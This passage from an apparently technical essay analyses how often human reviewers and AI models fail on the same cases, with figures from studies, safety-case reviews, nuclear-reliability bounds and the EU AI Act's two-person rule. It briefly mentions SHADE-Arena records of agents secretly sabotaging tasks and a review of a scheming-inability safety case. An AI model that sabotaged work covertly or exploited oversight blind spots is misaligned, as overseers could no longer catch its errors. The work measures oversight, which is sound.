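Xu and colleagues selected these 122 questions for the model's low confidence, so they are weak evidence about the difficulty covariance in ordinary use. The full set of 952 test questions is more informative. The model was wrong on 31% of them, and the majority of the unaided people were wrong on 50%. The model was wrong and the majority right on only about 9%, so both were wrong on about 22%, compared with the 16% expected if their errors were independent.

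Roughly half of this excess comes from mixing questions from very different sources. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, people failed on 88% and the model on 81%. On FACTS Search, which asks for facts that people can look up, people failed on 31% and the model on 13%. If failures were independent within each of the eight sources, people and the model would both have been wrong on 19% of all questions. An organisation that used the model for only one kind of task would therefore need the covariance for that task.

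The covariance may even be negative on one source, SHADE-Arena, which consists of records of AI agents at work. Some of the agents secretly sabotaged their task, and reviewers judged whether each agent's behaviour was suspicious. People failed on 58% of the records and the model on 42%, and they disagreed on about 60%. Both were therefore wrong on about 20%, compared with the 24% expected if their failures were independent. With only about a hundred records, this difference could be chance. It could also arise if either the people or the model called too many agents suspicious and the other called too few, because missed sabotage and false alarms never occur on the same record.

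Even participants in the unaided group could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they did not rely only on AI. If some of them repeated another language model's mistakes, their errors would overlap with GPT-5-mini's more than the errors of people working alone would. The participants were also not specialists, who might find quite different questions hard.

### Advice with citations

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested advice that people could check against its source. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Sixty-six law students, randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant, decided whether the filings in debt-collection cases from Los Angeles met seven legal requirements. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gave a recommendation on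 each requirement and quoted the evidence.

Each group had 204 case reviews. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time per requirement. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from fewer objections to valid filings. Counting each requirement separately, there were 89 defects, of which students missed 22 without the assistant and 14 with it. Only 8 of the roughly 75 errors the assistant prevented were therefore missed defects. If Hf means missing a defect, P(Hf) fell from 25% to 16%.

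These rates combine right and wrong advice, which the sequential model treats separately. Worledge and colleagues also compared the groups on the assistant's mistakes. Students who saw a wrong recommendation usually corrected it, but they were right slightly less often than unassisted students on the same questions. P(Hf | Mf), counting both kinds of error, was therefore below one half, and the advice seems to have raised it a little. The assistant was right far more often than it was wrong, so the benefit of its correct recommendations outweighed this increase in errors.

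The students could have had an error rate similar to the assistant's without simply copying it. On the requirement about the date of the last payment, the assistant was wrong in 13% of reviews and the students using it were wrong in 12%. If they corrected most of its mistakes on this requirement too, at least 5 of those 12 percentage points must come from reviews in which its recommendation was right.

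The two groups allow estimates of J for this assistant with and without advice. But the 204 reviews were spread over 168 cases, so most cases had only one reviewer per group. That is too few to measure how difficulty varies between cases or to tell whether the assistant is a better partner than a second student. Some missed defects may reflect lack of time, because any requirement a student had not finished after ten minutes automatically counted as satisfied.

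The reference answers are a more serious problem for estimating the difficulty covariance. Three law students, trained by a lawyer on the research team, decided them by majority vote. The measured J therefore leaves out any defect that the annotators, the participant and the assistant all missed.

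## What a safety argument may claim for the human check

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the system relies on a person to catch a model's errors, the case needs a limit on how often both will be wrong. Developers sometimes offer only a general impression that oversight works. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm either. The reviewers found no data or worked examples behind this premise and called it an intuitive analogy. Their counterexample was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a single faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

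Two other papers from 2026 make joint failure central to such arguments. One assumes that a person's errors overlap very little with a model's, and the other proposes to measure the overlap.

### Rating a model by the pair

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to tests that call a model unsafe because of its accuracy alone. The main target is LabSafety Bench, whose developers concluded that current models are unsafe for laboratory work because they identify fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that laboratories already have people looking for hazards, so a hazard goes unnoticed only if the person and the AI both miss it. Three examples illustrate the benefit:

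| | Person finds | AI finds | Both miss | Gain over the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 80% | 60% | 8% | 12 points |
| Average AI | 80% | 70% | 6% | 14 points |
| Average AI, tired person | 50% | 70% | 15% | 35 points |

Each "both miss" figure in the table is the product of the two miss rates, which assumes that the person and the AI fail independently. Radpour justifies this by arguing that an AI's failures are "entirely distinct" from a person's, since a language model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. The accuracy figures are hypothetical.

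The justification works for random lapses. If a tired researcher is equally likely to overlook any hazard, θ_H is the same on every case and the difficulty covariance is zero, whatever the AI's weaknesses. It doesn't work for hazards that are hard for both to recognise. Suppose, in a constructed version of the second row, that one hazard in five is subtle. The person misses 60% of the subtle hazards and 10% of the others, and the AI misses 70% and 20%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%, but

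J = 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 10%

The covariance is 4 percentage points, so the gain over the person alone falls from 14 points to 10. If the AI missed every hazard that the person missed, there would be no gain. The gain in the tired person's row is more robust because the AI misses only 30% of hazards. J therefore can't exceed 30%, and the pair finds at least 20 points more than the person would alone. Radpour's case is therefore strongest where the AI is clearly better than the person it supports.

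All of this requires the person to act on the AI's correct warnings and to stay as alert as before. Radpour recognises the first condition and concedes that errors become correlated when people defer uncritically to the AI, but maintains that they stay largely uncorrelated if the AI only advises or audits. The paper does not measure this, though it cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. If those pairs erred only when both the doctor and the AI were wrong, the AI was wrong on 55% of the cases that the doctors got wrong. If the AI's overall error rate was much lower than that, either many of the same cases were difficult for both, or the doctors sometimes rejected correct advice.

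Radpour's practical recommendation is sounder than the table, because future benchmarks that adopted it would report joint detection, error correlation and whether people follow the AI's warnings.

### Measuring the overlap

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) starts from software projects in which one family of models writes the code, defends it and tests it for weaknesses. The probability that a flaw escapes follows Littlewood and Miller's formula. The two difficulty functions are the builder's chance of introducing the flaw and the verifier's chance of missing it.

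Ghanem expects a positive covariance if the two share what the paper calls a generative substrate, which includes training data, an underlying model, a vendor and software tools. A model that tends to write a certain flaw probably also classifies it as normal code and won't flag it. The criterion in standards for independent verification is whether the verifier belongs to a separate organisation with its own budget and technical staff. Two organisations can meet that criterion and still license the same model.

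Ghanem proposes measuring a ratio ρ, the verifier's miss rate on the builder's own flaws divided by its miss rate on flaws planted independently of the builder. A value of 1 indicates independence. The ratio corresponds to Bishop's dependency factor, which is 5.2 for Model 1 in the two-model example, 4.1 for a second person and 0.54 for Model 2.

The ratio ρ, the verifier's miss rate on the builder's own flaws divided by its miss rate on planted flaws, depends on which flaws are planted. If they are unusually easy to spot, ρ will be high even if the verifier would do equally badly on any other builder's work. A low ρ also doesn't mean the verifier is good. A verifier that misses 40% of both kinds of flaw has ρ = 1, while one that misses 15% of the builder's flaws and 5% of planted ones has ρ = 3 but lets far fewer flaws through. A safety case therefore needs the miss rate on the builder's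 own flaws. The ratio is more useful for deciding whether a different kind of verifier might do better.

### Do people fail differently from models?

Ghanem considers the objection that people share a substrate too. Programmers read the same textbooks and copy the same idioms, and the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students had coincident failures without any AI involved. Ghanem replies that people needn't be independent of each other, because the relevant quantity is the covariance between this reviewer's failures and this builder's. A person and a model learn by different processes, from different data and for different purposes, so Ghanem expects their errors to overlap less than those of two models.

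The supporting evidence comes from deliberate attacks. Small changes to an image that reliably fool classifiers affect people only when they have very little time to look, and even then affect them much less than they affect classifiers. Malware disguised to get past a classifier still has to do its damage, and a human analyst can look for that. These results show that people and models can fail differently on inputs designed to fool a model. They don't measure how human and model failures covary on ordinary cases, where the evidence is mixed. In the British mammography trial, the tool's misses overlapped with a reader's about as much as a second reader's would have, but Tan and colleagues found little correlation between people's and models' errors on suspect photographs. Ghanem accepts that each human-AI pair has to be measured.

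The way an organisation runs its reviews can also destroy whatever independence the reviewer starts with. Ghanem describes several routes:

- Reviewers who see the model's verdict first may adopt its assumptions. In one experiment, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to think it secure.
- People stop checking a system that is nearly always right. Experts do this as well as novices, and instructing them not to has little effect.
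- Reviewers who no longer do the task themselves lose the skill to judge it.

Ghanem proposes recording the reviewer's judgement before revealing the model's, planting known faults among the real cases, scheduling regular practice without the model, and allowing enough time for each decision. Some failures would then be easy to notice, such as a reviewer who never overrules a model known to make errors and so isn't really reviewing its output.

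One of the paper's four hypotheses is that showing the verdict first raises ρ, but the paper reports no new experiment. The programming experiment supports this hypothesis only indirectly, because it measured the quality of people's own code and not how many of the assistant's flaws they missed. In the mammography trial, prompts barely raised the readers' miss rate on cancers the tool had missed, so the effect may sometimes be small.

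Ghanem also gives reasons to involve people that don't depend on ρ. If the specification wrongly allows harmful behaviour, a tool that checks code against it will approve that behaviour. Someone also has to decide what the system should do, answer for the result and be able to stop it. These are good reasons to put a person in charge, but they don't justify claiming a lower J in a safety case.

### Claims without joint data

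An assessor who knows only that p_H = 0.048 and p_M = 0.049, as in the two-model example, can't rule out a J of 0.048. The human check might then catch only 2% of the model's errors.

Nuclear engineers have long needed something between this limit and independence. Their standard method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook. An assessor judges how closely two human tasks are related, considering such things as how near they are in time and place and how similar the people are, and picks one of five levels of dependence. If p is the chance of failing at the second task by itself, the chance of failing after a failure at the first is:

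| Level | Formula | With p = 0.048 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.048 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.096 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.184 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.524 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

THERP's low dependence level is equivalent to assuming that one in twenty first failures makes the second certain and the other nineteen have no effect. For reliable people, this leaves a large gap between zero and low dependence. Someone who fails once in a thousand times has a conditional failure rate of 0.001 at zero dependence and about 0.051 at the next level. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, criticise THERP because its levels don't consistently cover the range of possible dependence.

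If an assessor treats the model's error as the first failure and the person's as the second, the person's true error rate when the model has erred is 0.249 with Model 1 and 0.026 with Model 2 in the two-model example. The first rate falls between THERP's moderate and high dependence levels. The second is below every level, including zero, because the person does better than usual on the cases Model 2 gets wrong, which THERP doesn't allow for. The models differ only in which cases are hard for them, and neither is closer to the staff in time, place or training, so the factors that determine the level wouldn't distinguish them.

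Failure rates by class of case are more informative. The staff in the example fail on 2% of routine cases and 30% of the hard cases, which make up a tenth of the total. If they fail equally often on every case within a class, they catch at least 70% of the model's errors, whichever cases those occur on, so J can't exceed 0.3 × 0.049 = 0.0147. This limit applies to any model with the same failure probability, including next year's replacement. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues address a similar problem in *A conservative bound for the probability of failure*, for a reactor with one hardware-only protection channel and one that uses software, without assuming that the two fail independently.

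The weak point is again the assumption of equal difficulty within a class. An assessor who doesn't want to make it can use the smaller of the two failure rates in each class:

Model 1: J ≤ 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039

Model 2: J ≤ 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.011

| Basis for the claim | J with Model 1 | J with Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure independence | 0.0024 | 0.0024 |
| THERP, low dependence | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |
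| THERP, moderate dependence | 0.0090 | 0.0090 |
| THERP, high dependence | 0.0257 | 0.0257 |
| Overall failure rates only | at most 0.048 | at most 0.048 |
| Staff's rates by class, equal difficulty within each | at most 0.0147 | at most 0.0147 |
| Both parties' rates by class | at most 0.039 | at most 0.011 |
| True value | 0.0122 | 0.0013 |

Assuming independence, or either of the two lower THERP levels, would understate J for Model 1. The limits in the next three rows are safe for both models if the failure rates are accurate and the stated assumptions hold, but all are far from Model 2's true value.

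### The cost of measuring J

Suppose the assessor wants to claim that J is no higher than 0.00235, the value independence would give. The assessor can test this directly by giving the pair representative cases with known answers and counting joint failures. If J were 0.00235, the chance of seeing none in n cases would be (1 − 0.00235)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 1,270, so that many cases without a joint failure would support the claim at 95% confidence.

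A pair with Model 1 would almost certainly fail this test, because it would be expected to produce about 15 joint failures. A pair with Model 2 would also fail it four times out of five, even though its true J is only about half the limit. To give that pair an 80% chance of passing, the test would need about 9,300 cases and would have to allow up to 14 joint failures.

The staff need to judge fewer cases if they see mainly those the model got wrong. For a fixed model with p_M = 0.049, 61 model errors without a staff failure would support the claim at 95% confidence, but finding them still takes about 1,250 cases with known answers.

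These calculations assume that test results are independent and that the failure probability is constant. A reviewer who is ill for a week could easily violate both. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how an assessor who has seen no failures can include doubts about independence in the calculation and still reach a conservative result.

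Measuring ρ is also recurring work. Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement whenever either party's model, vendor or fine-tuning changes, and a change of staff can matter just as much.

### A channel that may be perfect

Reactor engineers face much stricter targets and have looked for ways to reduce the number of tests they need. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers a complex channel A paired with a channel B so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail dangerously. The work was inspired by the Sizewell B reactor in England, where the main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and the backup is hard-wired.

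Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random case, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most

p_A × p_B

The two probabilities can be multiplied here because imperfection is a property of B as a whole and doesn't vary from case to case. When A fails, the case is probably hard, but a hard case doesn't make B any more likely to contain a flaw. If A fails once in a thousand cases and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that the system fails on a given case is at most 1 in 100,000.

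An assessor may still doubt something that both channels depend on, such as the safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term C for this doubt and suggest 0.00001 as a plausible, conservative value. In the example, that value would double the failure probability that the assessor can claim.

The method doesn't suit a human reviewer. Someone who misses one case in twenty is certainly imperfect, so p_B = 1 and the bound is no better than p_A. The same is true of any trained model that has already made a relevant error. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the reasoning to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a reviewer who regularly makes mistakes is far from quasi-perfect.

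This approach could suit a simple program added to the human-AI pair. If a pharmacist and a model together approve 1.2% of overdoses, a short program could automatically block any dose above the published maximum for the patient's weight. If the program has a 5% chance of containing a relevant flaw, the three together approve at most 0.05 × 1.2% = 0.06% of overdoses. A wrong weight in the record could mislead all three, so the assessor would have to account for that in C.

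### Confidence in "not worse than independence"

In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) start from an argument they heard from engineers who were licensing a protection system that was allowed to fail at most once in a million demands. The engineers multiplied failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for its two channels, and hoped these figures were pessimistic enough to make up for any dependence between the channels. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that the engineers had not shown that the pessimism in the figures offset the optimism of assuming independence.

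They ask the assessor for one more number, the doubt d that the channels are "not worse than independent". For a person and a model, this is the probability that J exceeds p_H × p_M. The worst case consistent with that belief is that J equals the product with probability 1 − d and the smaller failure probability otherwise. The assessor's probability that the pair will fail on the next case is therefore at most

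(1 − d) × p_H × p_M + d × min(p_H, p_M)

With the failure rates from the two-model example, a doubt of 10% gives 0.0069, about three times the independent value, and a doubt of 50% gives 0.025.

Testing then reduces the bound. Littlewood and Povyakalo use Bayes' rule to find the least favourable belief that fits both the stated doubt and a run of cases without a joint failure. For the same pair, if d was 10% at the start, their formula gives a bound of 0.0027 after 100 such cases. Without that initial belief, 100 cases would support only J ≤ 0.03 at 95% confidence.

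Most of the improvement comes from the assessor's initial belief, which may be wrong. A pair with Model 1 has a 29% chance of getting through 100 cases without a joint failure. An assessor who began with d at 10% would then claim a bound of 0.0027 for a pair whose true J is 0.0122. After 1,270 cases without a joint failure, the initial belief hardly affects the bound, which is 0.0024 if d was 10% and 0.0026 if it was 50%.

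Littlewood and Povyakalo themselves question whether anyone can give a meaningful value for d. Their only data come from Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which a statistical test failed to reject "not worse than independent" for 139 of 162 pairs. This suggests a doubt of 14%, which may be too low because many of the pairs failed too rarely for a test to detect dependence.

For a person and a model that find the same cases hard, the starting doubt should arguably be well above 50%, since both the mammography tool and GPT-5-mini failed together with people more often than independence predicts. With that much doubt, the method is of little use until someone has collected joint data. Littlewood and Povyakalo think its best use is to challenge other people's claims, and it works well for that here. Under the formula, a developer who claims J ≤ 0.005 for this pair without any joint tests must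 be at least 94% sure that the two fail together no more often than independence predicts. A regulator can reasonably ask for the evidence behind that confidence.

### Two people and a face match

Few laws specify how many people must check a model's output. *Article 14(5)* of the European Union's AI Act does so for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, or uses in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

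The rule isn't in force yet. High-risk obligations for uses of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment delaying key obligations took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, is 2 December 2027.

The two people form a 1-out-of-2 system against false matches, since a false match leads to action only if both confirm it. Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to them, and the variance of difficulty is probably large because the system selects the cases. It reports a false match when two people look alike to it, and they may well look alike to a human too. Suppose, as a constructed example, that half of the false matches are close look-alikes, which each person wrongly confirms 40% of the time, and the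 other half are plainly different faces, which each person confirms 2% of the time. One person would confirm 21% of false matches. If their failures were independent, two people would both confirm 4.4%, but the true figure is

0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.02² = 8.0%

The second person is still worth having, because the rate falls from 21% to 8%. With two people, though, either can block a correct match by mistake.

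Requiring two people to verify a match "separately" can secure conditional independence at best, and the article doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's answer. A recital, which explains the Act's purpose but isn't binding, says that one of the two may be the system's operator and that it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications. Both people know that the system has proposed a match, which may make them more inclined to see one. An organisation could reduce this effect by mixing in pairs of faces known not to match, which would also show how often its staff wrongly confirm a match. Article 14 sets no limit on that rate and doesn't require anyone to measure how often both people are wrong about the same match.
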